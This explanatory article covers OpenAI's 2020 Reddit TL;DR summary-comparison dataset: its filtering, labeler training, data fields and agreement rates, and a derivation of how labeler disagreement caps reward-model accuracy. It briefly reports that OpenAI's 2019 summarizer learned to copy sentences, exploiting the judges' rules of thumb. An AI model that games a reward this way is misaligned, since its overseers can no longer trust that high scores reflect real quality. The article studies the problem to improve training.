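# Reddit TL;DR summary comparisons and the limit that labeler disagreement sets on reward-model accuracy

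## What did OpenAI collect when it asked people to compare Reddit summaries?

In 2020 OpenAI published a set of human comparisons of short summaries of Reddit posts. For each comparison, a person read a post and two summaries of it and chose the better summary. OpenAI used 64,832 of these comparisons to train a reward model, a language model that gives any summary a numerical score, and then used the scores to train another model to write summaries. The data has since become one of the most popular datasets for research on training language models on human preferences.

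Researchers usually measure a reward model by how often it picks the summary that a person chose. But two people comparing the same two summaries often choose differently, so even an ideal model can't match every choice. How often it fails to match depends on who the people were, what they compared and how OpenAI recorded their choices.

### Why OpenAI wanted comparisons

The simplest way to teach a language model to summarize is imitation, which means training it to predict human-written summaries of posts word by word. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), the source of the comparison data, points out that this training does not distinguish important errors, such as made-up facts, from trivial ones, such as the wrong synonym. It also points out that the model learns to reproduce bad human summaries along with good ones.

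ROUGE, the standard automatic measure, also predicted human judgments poorly. It scores a summary by its word overlap with a human-written one. ROUGE agreed with the human judges about 57% of the time when both summaries came from imitation-trained models, and about 50% of the time, no better than chance, when both came from a model trained on human feedback.

In an earlier project, described in *Fine-tuning GPT-2*, OpenAI trained its main summarization models on 60,000 four-way comparisons made by people, and the models ended up copying whole sentences from the text. Copying is a safe way to be accurate, but OpenAI suspected that it also exploited simple rules of thumb the judges relied on. In a blog post about the newer project, *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, the company acknowledged that its earlier judges had often given high ratings to summaries the researchers found average.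 So for the 2020 data, the team focused much of its effort on the judges.

### The posts

OpenAI started with about 3 million Reddit posts whose authors had added a "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"), a one- or two-sentence summary of the post. These summaries were free to collect, but their quality varied widely.

Stiennon and colleagues removed nearly 20,000 exact duplicates from the collection, kept only top-level posts from 29 forums that a general reader can follow, and dropped posts on certain topics, such as graphic sex and suicide. They also dropped follow-up posts (titles starting with "Edit" or "Update") and anything longer than 512 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). That left 287,790 posts. They then filtered by summary, removing some for profanity and keeping only those between 24 and 48 tokens long. The final set has 123,169 posts, of which they held out about 5% for validation.

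The length rule matters because people tend to prefer longer summaries, so a model can win comparisons just by writing more. Keeping summaries within a narrow range of lengths let the team check how much of a model's advantage came from length alone.

About two thirds of the training posts are about relationship problems, and 54% come from the forum r/relationships alone. The team considered news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, the more common choice at the time, but decided they were too easy because judges preferred the first three sentences of an article to its official summary.

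### How the labelers worked

OpenAI hired about 80 contractors, here called labelers, through the freelancing site Upwork and two labeling companies, Scale and Lionbridge. It paid them by the hour rather than per comparison.

Before hiring most of the labelers, the researchers did many comparisons themselves, discussed their disagreements with a few early labelers, and drafted instructions. New labelers then went through paid training on a shared set of summaries. For some comparisons, they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. OpenAI kept the labelers who met minimum standards for speed and agreement with the researchers.

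The instructions named six qualities of a good summary, roughly in order of weight:

1. essence (does it represent the post?)
2. clarity
3. accuracy
4. purpose (does it do the same job as the post, such as asking for advice?)
5. concision
6. style

OpenAI gave labelers no formula for trading one quality against another and expected them to learn this through practice and feedback. Labelers could still disagree, as they did in one of the paper's examples. A woman whose mother left when she was 14 worries that she will cry while shopping for a wedding dress with her future mother-in-law. One summary covers more of her post but claims she has doubts about trying on dresses, which she never quite wrote. The other is accurate but mentions only the fear of crying and giving offense. Four labelers chose the first and three chose the second. Neither group was careless, but the case is not typical,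 because Stiennon and colleagues picked it by hand for its difficulty.

Labelers first read the summaries without the post and wrote down what each one seemed to mean. The team found that writing these notes brought out ambiguities that someone who had already read the post would miss. The labelers then read the post and rated the two summaries on a 9-point scale, from confident that one was better to confident that the other was.

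In most cases, OpenAI had only one labeler judge each pair of summaries, to get as many judgments as possible for the money. About 10 to 20% of each labeler's questions came from a shared pool, which let OpenAI compare labelers with one another. The researchers also judged some pairs themselves and tracked agreement throughout the project. They showed labelers their disagreements, ran a chat room and office hours, held occasional video calls, and fired the lowest performers.

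The comparisons come from people OpenAI selected and trained to share its own idea of a good summary, not from random Reddit readers. Their choices therefore reflect both what they liked and how well the selection and training worked.

Little is known about who the labelers were. Twenty-one of them, about a quarter of the workforce, answered a voluntary, anonymous survey. Of those who answered, about 62% were women, 43% were white and 24% Southeast Asian, 45% were American and 30% Filipino, and two thirds were under 40. Most had at least an undergraduate degree. These percentages describe the whole workforce only roughly, because the sample was small and self-selected.

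### One comparison, field by field

The notes released with the code for OpenAI's *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (2020) include a complete sample record. The post, from r/legaladvice, is about a driver in the Netherlands who had a collision at an intersection, believes the other driver was speeding, and wants to know how to get an investigation.

| Field | In the sample | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
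| info | post ID, title, text, "legaladvice" | the post and its forum |
| summaries: text | two short texts | the candidates |
| summaries: policy | "sup4_ppo_rm3_kl10" and "ref" | the source of each summary |
| summaries: note | "Unclear what happened." (for the second) | the labeler's reading before seeing the post |
| choice | 1 | the position of the preferred summary, counting from 0 |
| worker | a 30-character string | an anonymous ID for the labeler |
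| batch | batch9 | the round of data collection |
| split | train | whether the post is for training or validation |
| extra: confidence | 8 | the mark on the 9-point scale |

A policy is a model that writes summaries, and the long policy name describes the model's training. OpenAI took a model from its fourth round of imitation training (sup4) and trained it further with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, against its third reward model (rm3). The trained model ended about 10 units from its starting point in KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. "Ref" is the summary by the post's own author.

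The labeler chose the author's summary, probably because of errors in the model's version. The car slid 2 to 3 meters, but the model's version gives this as "2-3m damage" and reads as if the author had been speeding.

In the confidence field, 1 almost certainly means the labeler was sure the first summary was better, and 9 means they were sure the second was. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) took 1 to mean very low confidence in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, which rebuilt OpenAI's pipeline from the released files. Their largest reward model picked the chosen summary in 76.5% of comparisons marked 9, which they expected, and in 79.5% of those marked 1, which they could not explain. A two-ended scale would explain both results. It also fits the rest of their breakdown, where accuracy falls to about 58 or 59% at 4 and 6 and no comparison is marked 5. Distance from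 5 is therefore the better measure for weighting comparisons by confidence.

Later works, including *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (2024), used the worker ID to model individual labelers.

### Where the summaries came from

OpenAI collected the comparisons in batches throughout the project. After each batch, it trained a new reward model on all the comparisons so far, used that model to produce better summaries, and sent some of those to labelers to compare. Stiennon and colleagues give counts for each pair of summary sources, and adding them up shows how the mix of sources changed.

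| Reward model | Training comparisons | Sources new at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| rm1 | 10,790 | authors' summaries; a small imitation-trained policy |
| rm2 | 41,914 | larger imitation-trained policies; best of 8 samples |
| rm3 | 47,145 | a first policy trained by reinforcement learning; best of 63 |
| rm4 | 64,709 | three more reinforcement-learning policies; best of up to 512 |

"Best of 8" means that a policy wrote eight summaries and OpenAI kept the one that its current reward model scored highest.

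In the final training set, about 44% of comparisons include the Reddit poster's own summary, and another 41% compare two summaries from the same policy. These same-policy pairs became harder to judge over time. Nearly half of the comparisons added for rm4 pair two samples from a single reinforcement-learning policy, which Stiennon and colleagues describe as the hardest kind to judge. They say they had no systematic plan and sampled from whatever seemed best at the time.

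The mix of comparisons changed over months, and the labelers' standards could have changed too. To check, OpenAI included comparisons between the Reddit posters' own summaries and those of an imitation-trained policy in most batches. The rate at which labelers preferred one to the other stayed roughly constant.

### Why the files hold more than 64,832 comparisons

The downloadable data has far more rows than the headline number. *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs* (2024) puts the total at 179,000, and *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) splits it into about 93,000 for training and 86,000 for validation. Huang and colleagues give the exact training figure as 92,858. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) gives the same number, spread over 14,767 posts, or about six comparisons per post.

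OpenAI released its evaluation data along with its training data, which explains most of the validation half. Its notes describe the batches after batch 10 as primarily evaluation. OpenAI used posts marked "valid1" to select models during development and kept those marked "valid2" for final results. A small part of the validation half, 2,284 comparisons by Huang and colleagues' count, is about news articles, not Reddit posts.

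The training split is harder to explain, because its 92,858 comparisons are still 43% more than the 64,832 that Stiennon and colleagues report. Of these, 5,614 pair two samples from the 6.7-billion-parameter imitation-trained policy, a kind of comparison missing from OpenAI's list of training data. They may come from a batch collected too late for the reward model rm4. But the released split also has more comparisons of the kinds that are on the list. For example, it has 18,065 between post authors' summaries and those from the policy sup2, while Stiennon and colleagues list 12,779.

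Perhaps they counted each pair once even when several labelers judged it. That cannot explain the whole difference if the shared pool was the size they describe, since removing a fifth of the 18,065 would still leave about 14,450. Data cleaning may account for the rest. Huang and colleagues also complain that the batches and splits have little documentation. Training a reward model on the public training split uses considerably more comparisons than OpenAI used for its final models.

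The training and validation splits also contain different kinds of summaries. The training split covers 47 pairings of sources, while the Reddit part of the validation split covers 241. The additions include summaries from models with no summarization training, post titles used as summaries, and summaries from policies that OpenAI had deliberately over-optimized against a reward model. A score on the full validation split therefore partly measures how well a reward model generalizes beyond its training data.

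### The reward model and its accuracy

To build a reward model, OpenAI took an imitation-trained summarizer and added a final layer that outputs one number. Write $r(x, y)$ for the score of summary $y$ of post $x$. The scores become predictions through the Bradley-Terry model, an assumption about how scores relate to choices. It holds that the probability of a person preferring $y_1$ to $y_0$ depends only on the difference between the two scores:

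$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_0) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_0)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of 0.5 multiplies the odds of being preferred by about 1.6, and a lead of 2 gives a probability of 88%. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the probabilities, because they depend only on differences. OpenAI chose the constant so that the authors' summaries had an average score of zero.

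Training adjusts the model so that the choices people actually made become as probable as possible. With $y_c$ for the chosen summary and $y_r$ for the rejected one, the loss to be minimized is the average over all training comparisons $D$:

$$\text{loss} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_c,\,y_r) \sim D}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big)\big]$$

Accuracy is cruder. It is the share of held-out comparisons in which the chosen summary gets the higher score. Take four invented comparisons:

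| Chosen | Rejected | Difference | Predicted probability of the choice | Loss | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 82% | 0.20 | yes |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 55% | 0.60 | yes |
| −0.4 | 0.6 | −1.0 | 27% | 1.31 | no |
| 1.1 | −0.9 | 2.0 | 88% | 0.13 | yes |

The accuracy is 3 out of 4, or 75%, and the average loss is 0.56. A model that gave every summary the same score would have a loss of 0.69 and, if ties were broken at random, an accuracy of 50%. The second row counts as fully correct even though the model gave the two summaries nearly equal scores.

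The third row counts as a full failure, but the table doesn't show whether the model or the labeler was wrong. The model may have misjudged the summaries, or it may have correctly predicted what most labelers would choose, and this labeler was one of the 27%. Most pairs have only one recorded choice, so the two cases look the same.

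## How often did the labelers and researchers agree?

OpenAI could measure disagreement only on the minority of pairs that more than one person judged. Across the training comparisons, two labelers who saw the same pair chose the same summary 72% of the time. They agreed less often on harder pairs. Researchers agreed about 95% of the time when they discussed a comparison.

Stiennon and colleagues calculated agreement rates from which summary each person preferred, ignoring how confident they were. They dropped any comparison where either person was indifferent. A labeler who chose at random would therefore agree with anyone else 50% of the time.

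| Comparisons | Judges | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| All training comparisons | two labelers | 72% |
| All training comparisons | labeler and researcher | 73% ± 3 |
| Final evaluations against the posters' own summaries | two labelers | 73% ± 2 |
| Final evaluations against the posters' own summaries | labeler and researcher | 73% ± 3 |
| Pairs from the 1.3B imitation-trained policy | labeler and researcher | 77% ± 2 |
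| Pairs from the 1.3B imitation-trained policy | two researchers | 73% ± 4 |
| Hardest pairs | two researchers | about 65% |
| Easiest pairs | two researchers | about 80% |
| Pairs the researchers had discussed | two researchers | about 95% |

"1.3B" means 1.3 billion parameters. Each "±" is one standard error, so the true rate should fall within the range about two times in three. The 73% agreement between labelers and researchers on the training comparisons is an estimate that gives more weight to labelers who did more of the work.

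Agreement between labelers and researchers ranged from about 65% for the least proficient labelers on the hardest pairs to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest. The hardest pairs were two summaries from the same reinforcement-learning policy, sampled at high temperature, which makes word choice more random. The easiest pairs compared a sample from an imitation-trained policy with the poster's own summary. The range reflects both labeler skill and pair difficulty, but difficulty probably accounts for most of it, because the researchers' agreement with one another also varied by 15 points.

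The 95% doesn't measure how often two people agree when they judge separately. Some researchers may have changed their minds after hearing about an error they had missed, or they may have deferred to their colleagues. The labelers' figures may include a little of the same effect, since they could discuss difficult comparisons in their chat room.

### Pairs from a single model

Stiennon and colleagues also measured agreement on pairs where one model wrote both summaries at the same temperature. This removed differences in quality between models, which can make the choice easy.

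| Model that wrote both summaries | Two labelers | Labeler and a group of other labelers |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3B, imitation-trained | 68.6% ± 1.7 | 74.4% ± 2.0 |
| 6.7B, imitation-trained | 70.8% ± 2.6 | 73.1% ± 2.9 |
| 6.7B, trained on human feedback | 60.4% ± 5.9 | 66.0% ± 7.6 |
| 6.7B, imitation-trained, on news articles | 66.9% ± 4.3 | 74.5% ± 6.8 |

The right-hand column compares one labeler's choice with the majority label of several others. Researchers judged enough pairs to give a reliable figure only for the 1.3B model. On those pairs, researchers agreed with each other 73.4% ± 4.1 of the time, with single labelers 77.7% ± 2.1, and with groups of labelers 84.4% ± 3.3.

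Some of these samples are small. The 60.4% figure has a standard error of 5.9 points, about what 70 independent comparisons would give, while the 68.6% in the top row is as precise as a figure from about 750. The range within two standard errors of 60.4% runs from 49% to 72%. Labelers may well have found it harder to choose between summaries from the human-feedback model, as the 65% for the hardest pairs suggests, but the drop from 70.8% to 60.4% could also be due to chance.

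In the 1.3B figures, labelers matched researchers 9 points more often than they matched each other, a gap of more than three standard errors. This is hard to explain by saying the researchers were steadier judges, because steadier judges should also match each other more often, and the researchers didn't.

A short calculation shows how far off they were. Count a choice of the first summary as +1 and of the second as −1. For each pair of summaries, let $l$ be the labelers' average choice and $r$ the researchers'. If people choose independently and both groups are large, the agreement rates are

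$$A_{LL} = \frac{1 + \overline{l^2}}{2}, \qquad A_{LR} = \frac{1 + \overline{l r}}{2}, \qquad A_{RR} = \frac{1 + \overline{r^2}}{2},$$

where a bar means the average over all pairs. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality requires $(\overline{lr})^2 \le \overline{l^2} \cdot \overline{r^2}$. The measured rates give $\overline{lr} = 0.554$ and $\overline{l^2} = 0.372$, so $\overline{r^2}$ must be at least 0.825. Two researchers would then have to agree at least 91% of the time, and they agreed 73% of the time.

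Sampling error and the small number of researchers could explain part of the gap, but the rates most likely come from different comparisons. The researchers may have judged easier pairs, or pairs that better labelers had also judged. The difference between 68.6 and 77.7 is therefore not a reliable measure of differences between people.

Labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. This suggests that labelers matched researchers' judgments about as well as other researchers did. The 4-point difference doesn't show that labelers did better, because its combined standard error is about 4.5 points.

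### Why some pairs divide people

*The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) gives two examples from OpenAI's data, each with 22 votes. In the first, both summaries describe a choice between revisiting childhood places and going somewhere new on a road trip across the US, and one also includes a question about the best route. The vote was 11 to 11. In the second, the poster is dating a married man who still lives with his wife. All 22 people chose the summary that explains this clearly over one that includes a confusing line about what friends see when they look at the poster.

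Gooding and Mansoor argue that agreement depends heavily on the gap in quality between the two summaries. An OpenAI test fits this. Labelers edited summaries to improve them, and other labelers, who did not know which version had been edited, preferred the edited version 84.1% of the time. When the edit made the summary shorter, the rate was 76.4%.

The 72% average therefore combines pairs on which everyone agrees with pairs on which people agree about as often as chance. If OpenAI had collected more pairs from a single policy and fewer that included the poster's summary, the average would probably have been lower with the same labelers.

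A pair can also be close because each summary is better at something different. In the wedding-dress example, labelers split 4 to 3. The summary with four votes wrongly describes the woman as unsure whether to try on dresses, but it also covers her bridal party. The post discusses the bridal party at some length, including the woman's best friend, who lives out of state, and her sister, who feels entitled to be maid of honor.

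The other summary, though accurate, leaves out why she expects to cry, and everything about the bridal party.

OpenAI's instructions placed essence above accuracy, which seems to favor the first summary. But that summary's error concerns the main worry in the post, so a labeler could reasonably decide that the summary fails on essence too. OpenAI also had a rubric for rating single summaries from 1 to 7. A summary that makes any claim not in the post can score at most 5 for accuracy, and one that leaves out important information scores about 4 for coverage. Both summaries would lose points, and the labelers would still have to decide which loss matters more.

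The seven people split 4 to 3, so only 9 of their 21 pairs agreed, or 43%. Seven coin tosses would split 4 to 3 one way or the other about 55% of the time, so the vote is hardly evidence that either summary is better. Stiennon and colleagues chose the example from ten comparisons on which at least four labelers had voted and each summary had at least 40% of the votes.

### What happens to ties

Leaving out ties raises agreement, because people are most likely to disagree when they can't see much difference. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) reports a separate test in which trained staff and outside annotators judged 209 pairs of chatbot answers and could call them equal. Agreement was 70% over all pairs and 77% when counting only pairs with a stated preference.

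The 77% agreement rate seems to count cases where one group had a preference and the other saw a tie as disagreements, because the groups made opposite choices only 6.5% of the time. OpenAI dropped a comparison if either person was indifferent. Under that rule, the same figures would give about 92% agreement.

The effect on OpenAI's data was probably much smaller. Eight points on the 9-point scale express a preference, so labelers could record a slight preference, while annotators in the other test had to choose between "better" and "same". The effect is hard to check because the released files seem to contain no ties.

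Agreement rates are not comparable between projects that score ties differently, even when the rates are similar. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), a study of openly available training data for chatbots, also reports 0.72 agreement between two annotators comparing answers, but it gives half a point when only one of them marks a tie.

### How much better than chance is 72%?

Two people who toss coins agree half the time, so 72% sounds more impressive than it is. The usual correction, Cohen's kappa, compares the observed agreement $A$ with the agreement $C$ expected by chance:

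$$\kappa = \frac{A - C}{1 - C} = \frac{0.72 - 0.50}{1 - 0.50} = 0.44$$

A score of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. A score of 0.44 would result if everyone saw the same winner on 44% of pairs and tossed a coin on the other 56%. They would then agree on the 44% plus half of the 56%, or 72% of pairs. Real pairs don't divide this neatly, but the labelers were a little less than halfway from guessing to complete agreement. On Landis and Koch's widely used scale, this is "moderate" agreement.

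The calculation assumes that the first and second summary are equally likely to win. When one answer is much more common than the other, correcting for chance agreement can greatly change the result. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), experts agreed 84.7% of the time on whether points in human-written peer reviews were correct, yet kappa was only 0.12. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) explains a milder case, in which four AI judges labeled 86% of legal answers "fully supported". Judges who gave that label at the same rate without reading the answers would agree about three quarters of the time.

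This problem doesn't arise with two equally likely choices. Kappa is then just the agreement rate on a different scale, so it adds no information about the labelers. It is useful, though, for comparing them with people who had a different number of options, as in OpenAI's earlier study.

### The mismatch in the 2019 study

OpenAI watched agreement so closely because its labelers and researchers had wanted different things in their previous project. For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues asked labelers from Scale to pick the best of four summaries. A majority of three labelers preferred the final model's summary to the poster's own on 96% of Reddit posts, and preferred a copy of the post's first three sentences to the poster's summary on 97%.

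Ziegler and colleagues did not think copied sentences made better summaries than the ones people had written, and they concluded that the labelers had judged quality by a different standard from theirs. They had told labelers to penalize inaccuracy but had not mentioned copying. That made copying a safe choice, and labelers who mainly checked for it could work fast. Scale was also collecting labels continuously while the model trained, so a poor labeler's answers could reach the model before anyone noticed.

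Afterwards, two of the authors answered 100 questions that five labelers had each answered. They did this for Reddit summaries and for a separate task about cheerful writing. The table shows the Reddit results beside the 2020 figures for pairs from the 1.3B model, with kappa calculated from the published rates. Chance agreement is 25% with four options and 50% with two.

| Judges | 2019, best of four | Kappa | 2020, better of two | Kappa |
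|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two labelers | 46% ± 2 | 0.28 | 68.6% ± 1.7 | 0.37 |
| Labeler and researcher | 38% ± 5 | 0.17 | 77.7% ± 2.1 | 0.55 |
| Two researchers | 61% ± 5 | 0.48 | 73.4% ± 4.1 | 0.47 |

In their main text, Ziegler and colleagues report that they agreed with their labelers 46% of the time on Reddit summaries. This looks like a mistake, because the rates they give there for both summaries and cheerful writing are the ones their appendix lists for agreement between labelers.

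After correcting for chance, agreement among researchers was about the same in 2020 as in 2019, but agreement between researchers and labelers was much higher. Even with the lower 73% figure from the full training data, kappa would be 0.46, up from 0.17 a year earlier. The comparison is rough, because the summaries came from different models and kappa does not correct for the difficulty of choosing among four similar texts. But those differences seem unlikely to explain such a large change in researcher–labeler agreement when agreement among researchers barely changed.

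In 2019 the labelers also agreed with each other more often than with the researchers, as one would expect if the labelers shared a different standard. The 8-point gap is about one and a half standard errors, so the labelers' preference for copied sentences is better evidence of a shared standard. This is a worse problem than carelessness because careless mistakes tend to cancel out over many labels, whereas more labels from people who prefer copying will train a model to copy more reliably.

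In a LessWrong discussion of OpenAI's 2020 work, the blogger nostalgebraist raised a related worry that a model trained on someone's choices will please that person more than other models do. As far as nostalgebraist could tell, the same labelers had supplied the training data and the final evaluations. Ziegler and colleagues had called using the same labelers for both "perilous" in their own study.

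On the final evaluations, the researchers agreed with the labelers 73% of the time, as often as the labelers agreed with each other. This is some evidence that the labelers were not simply rewarding habits the researchers would have rejected. But comparing the labelers with an outside group would have been a better test, because the researchers had taught the labelers what to look for. Stiennon and colleagues warn against treating researchers' choices as the gold standard on tasks where people disagree about what a model should do. They recommend hiring labelers from the groups the technology affects.

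### A confidence threshold for each labeler

The researchers also used their own choices to decide which labels to trust most. For each labeler, they looked for a confidence level above which that person's choices would match the researchers' 80% of the time on average. A single cutoff would not have worked as well, because people use a 9-point scale differently and one labeler's "fairly sure" may be as reliable as another's "certain".

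Here is an invented labeler with 100 choices that a researcher has also judged. Confidence is the distance from the middle of the scale.

| Confidence | Choices | Matches with researcher | Match rate at this level or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20 | 18 | 90% |
| 3 | 30 | 24 | 84% |
| 2 | 30 | 21 | 79% |
| 1 | 20 | 11 | 74% |

This labeler's threshold would be between 2 and 3, which keeps half of the choices. For a more careful labeler, the threshold might keep nearly all of the choices, and for an erratic one, only a few. The 80% is an average, so the least confident choices kept can be less reliable than that.

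OpenAI applied the thresholds to the validation data it used to choose between reward models. This made the labels cleaner and the comparisons easier, so a reward model's accuracy on them should be higher than on the full set.

A person's strong preferences may also be more stable than their slight ones. In an experiment on chatbot answers for *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time. The rate was 73.9% where they had first called an answer "much better" and 58.6% where they had called it "slightly better", but with so few comparisons, this difference could be chance. Some of the disagreement behind the 72% rate for OpenAI's labelers may likewise come from each person's own inconsistency.

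## Why does disagreement limit reward-model accuracy, and where does the limit lie?

A reward model gives each summary one score, whoever is judging, so it always picks the same summary from a given pair. If 80% of labelers prefer that summary, the model matches a randomly chosen labeler 80% of the time, and more training can't raise the figure. The average of this best possible match over all pairs is the accuracy ceiling, the highest expected accuracy such a model can reach against single labels. (A model that knows who is judging could do better, because it could predict who will side with the minority.)

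OpenAI's labelers agreed with each other 72% of the time. The limit on a reward model's accuracy is usually higher than the labelers' agreement rate, because an ideal model always picks the summary most labelers prefer, while an individual labeler sometimes picks the other one.

### One pair of summaries

Let $q$ be the probability that a randomly chosen labeler picks the more popular summary of a pair on a given occasion, so that $q$ lies between 1/2 and 1. The definition includes the occasion because people aren't perfectly consistent. A model that picks the popular summary matches the labeler with probability $q$, while picking the other one lowers this to $1-q$, or leaves it unchanged if $q = 1/2$.

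Two randomly chosen labelers agree if both pick the popular summary or both pick the other one:

$$a = q^2 + (1-q)^2$$

With an 80–20 split, that is 64% plus 4%, or 68%. The best model does 12 points better than the labelers do with each other. In general, the difference is

$$q - a = (1-q)(2q-1)$$

Neither factor can be negative, so the best model matches a labeler at least as often as two labelers agree with each other. The difference is zero only when all labelers agree or they split evenly.

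| Split between labelers | Best model matches a labeler | Two labelers agree | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–50 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 60–40 | 60% | 52% | 8 |
| 75–25 | 75% | 62.5% | 12.5 |
| 90–10 | 90% | 82% | 8 |
| 100–0 | 100% | 100% | 0 |

### From one pair to the whole dataset

OpenAI's 72% is an average over many pairs, and very different mixes of pairs can produce the same average. To see how much the mix matters, let $m = 2q - 1$ be the margin by which the popular summary wins. The margin is 0 for an even split and 1 for a unanimous choice. Let $A$ be the average agreement rate and $C$ the ceiling. With a bar for the average over pairs,

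$$C = \frac{1 + \overline{m}}{2}, \qquad A = \frac{1 + \overline{m^2}}{2}$$

The agreement rate therefore determines the average squared margin, which is $2A - 1$. This also equals Cohen's kappa when both choices are equally likely. The ceiling depends on the average unsquared margin, and two facts about averages give it upper and lower bounds.

Squaring a number between 0 and 1 never makes it larger, so $\overline{m}$ is at least $\overline{m^2}$, and therefore $C \ge A$. The two are equal only if every pair is either unanimous or evenly split.

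The variance of the margins, $\overline{m^2} - \overline{m}^2$, can't be negative, so $\overline{m}$ is at most $\sqrt{2A-1}$. It reaches that value only if every pair has the same margin, which means that all pairs are equally hard. Together,

$$A \;\le\; C \;\le\; \frac{1 + \sqrt{2A - 1}}{2}$$

For $A = 72\%$, $\sqrt{2A - 1}$ is 0.663 and the ceiling lies between 72% and 83.2%. The ceiling is 72% if labelers all agree on 44% of pairs and split evenly on the other 56%, because a perfect model then gets the 44% right and half of the rest. It is 83.2% if labelers split about 83 to 17 on every pair.

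Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, proved a similar limit for tasks in which each item has a true label that nobody observes. Annotators' average accuracy against the true label is at most $\sqrt{A}$, provided that one annotator being right doesn't make another less likely to be right. If the popular summary counts as the true label, their limit for OpenAI's labelers is 84.9%. This is a little looser than 83.2% because their proof leaves out the cases where two annotators agree on a wrong answer. With only two options, those cases have probability $(1-q)^2$, which the formula above includes.

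### Where the ceiling lies for OpenAI's labelers

Some pairs are easy to judge, some are hard, and many are in between. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, assume that annotators are more likely to pick the better answer when the gap between the two answers' true scores is larger. The Bradley-Terry model is a special case of this assumption. In one of their examples, a single language model writes both answers and the scores follow a normal distribution, so small gaps are more common than large ones.

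This reasonably describes two summaries from the same policy. If labelers also follow the Bradley-Terry model, the agreement rate determines how widely the scores vary, which in turn determines the ceiling. The middle column below lists the resulting ceilings.

| Comparisons and agreement rate | Ceiling if pairs are unanimous or evenly split | Ceiling if scores are normally distributed | Ceiling if pairs are equally hard |
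|---|---|---|---|
| All training comparisons, 72% | 72% | about 80% | 83.2% |
| Pairs from the 1.3B imitation-trained policy, 68.6% | 68.6% | about 77% | 80.5% |
| Pairs from the 6.7B human-feedback policy, 60.4% | 60.4% | about 69% | 72.8% |

The bottom row is a rough estimate, because the 60.4% has a standard error of almost 6 points. Still, disagreement among the same labelers probably limits reward-model accuracy to a much lower level on these pairs than on the dataset as a whole.

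In OpenAI's data for the 1.3B policy, the majority label of a group of other labelers matched a single labeler's choice 74.4% of the time, with a standard error of 2 points. The group voted without knowing whose choice it would be compared with, and a shared reward model isn't given that information either. The best model must therefore do at least as well as the group on average. This raises the lower end of the range from 68.6% to 74.4%, within sampling error, and leaves about 74% to 80%.

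The group's result also gives some evidence about the mix of pairs. If every pair were unanimous or evenly split, adding voters wouldn't help, and the group would match a labeler only 68.6% of the time. The measured figure is a little more than two combined standard errors above that. Groups of three would reach about 72% if scores were normally distributed and 74.4% if all pairs were equally hard. OpenAI's groups had at least three members, and larger groups do better, so the measured figure fits either case. A ceiling in the high 70s, perhaps 80%, seems most likely for these pairs.

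The ceiling for the full training set is harder to estimate. It is probably below 83.2% because the set mixes easy and hard pairs, but the 72% agreement rate alone isn't enough to determine how far below.

### What the calculation assumes

The formulas assume that labelers judge each pair independently. Shared training doesn't violate this assumption, because it changes how many labelers prefer each summary, and $q$ already includes that. But if labelers discussed shared pairs in their chat room, their judgments of those pairs wouldn't be independent, and both ends of the range would be too high.

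For these figures to be accurate, the pairs that several people judged must also resemble the rest. OpenAI used a shared pool of pairs to calibrate its labelers, and that pool might have contained more instructive, difficult cases than their ordinary work did. If so, the true ceiling would be higher than these figures.

Finally, the agreement rate gives the ceiling only for a test set with the same mix of pairs and labelers as the comparisons it was measured on. The 72% comes from the training comparisons, so it doesn't give the ceiling for the released validation split, which covers many more kinds of summaries, or for the high-confidence labels that OpenAI used to choose between reward models.

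Even when all this holds, a model can score above the ceiling on a single test by luck, because the ceiling limits only expected accuracy. If the ceiling is 80%, a perfect model would score between about 77.5% and 82.5% in most tests of 1,000 comparisons. The ceiling also applies only if the model hasn't seen the test labels, because a model that has memorized individual choices can match all of them.

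### Correcting a score for label error

A model's score against single labels understates how often it picks the summary that most labelers prefer. Let $e$ be the chance that a single label goes against the majority of all labelers, and suppose it is the same for every pair. If a model picks the majority's choice with probability $t$, it can match a label in two ways. Both can follow the majority, or both can go against it. Its score is therefore

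$$s = t(1-e) + (1-t)e, \qquad \text{so} \qquad t = \frac{s - e}{1 - 2e}$$

A perfect model has $t = 1$ and scores $1 - e$, which is the ceiling.

Suppose a model scores 70% on comparisons where labelers agree 72% of the time. If all pairs are equally hard, $e$, the chance that a label differs from the majority's choice, is 16.8%. The model then picks the majority's choice on about 80% of pairs, so it still has considerable room to improve.

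Suppose instead that 44% of pairs are unanimous and the rest are evenly split. The even splits give any model 28 points. The other 42 of this model's 70 points came from the unanimous pairs, out of a possible 44, so it is right on 95% of the pairs that have a right answer. The same 70% can come from a mediocre model or a nearly perfect one, depending on how often the labelers disagree, which the score doesn't measure.

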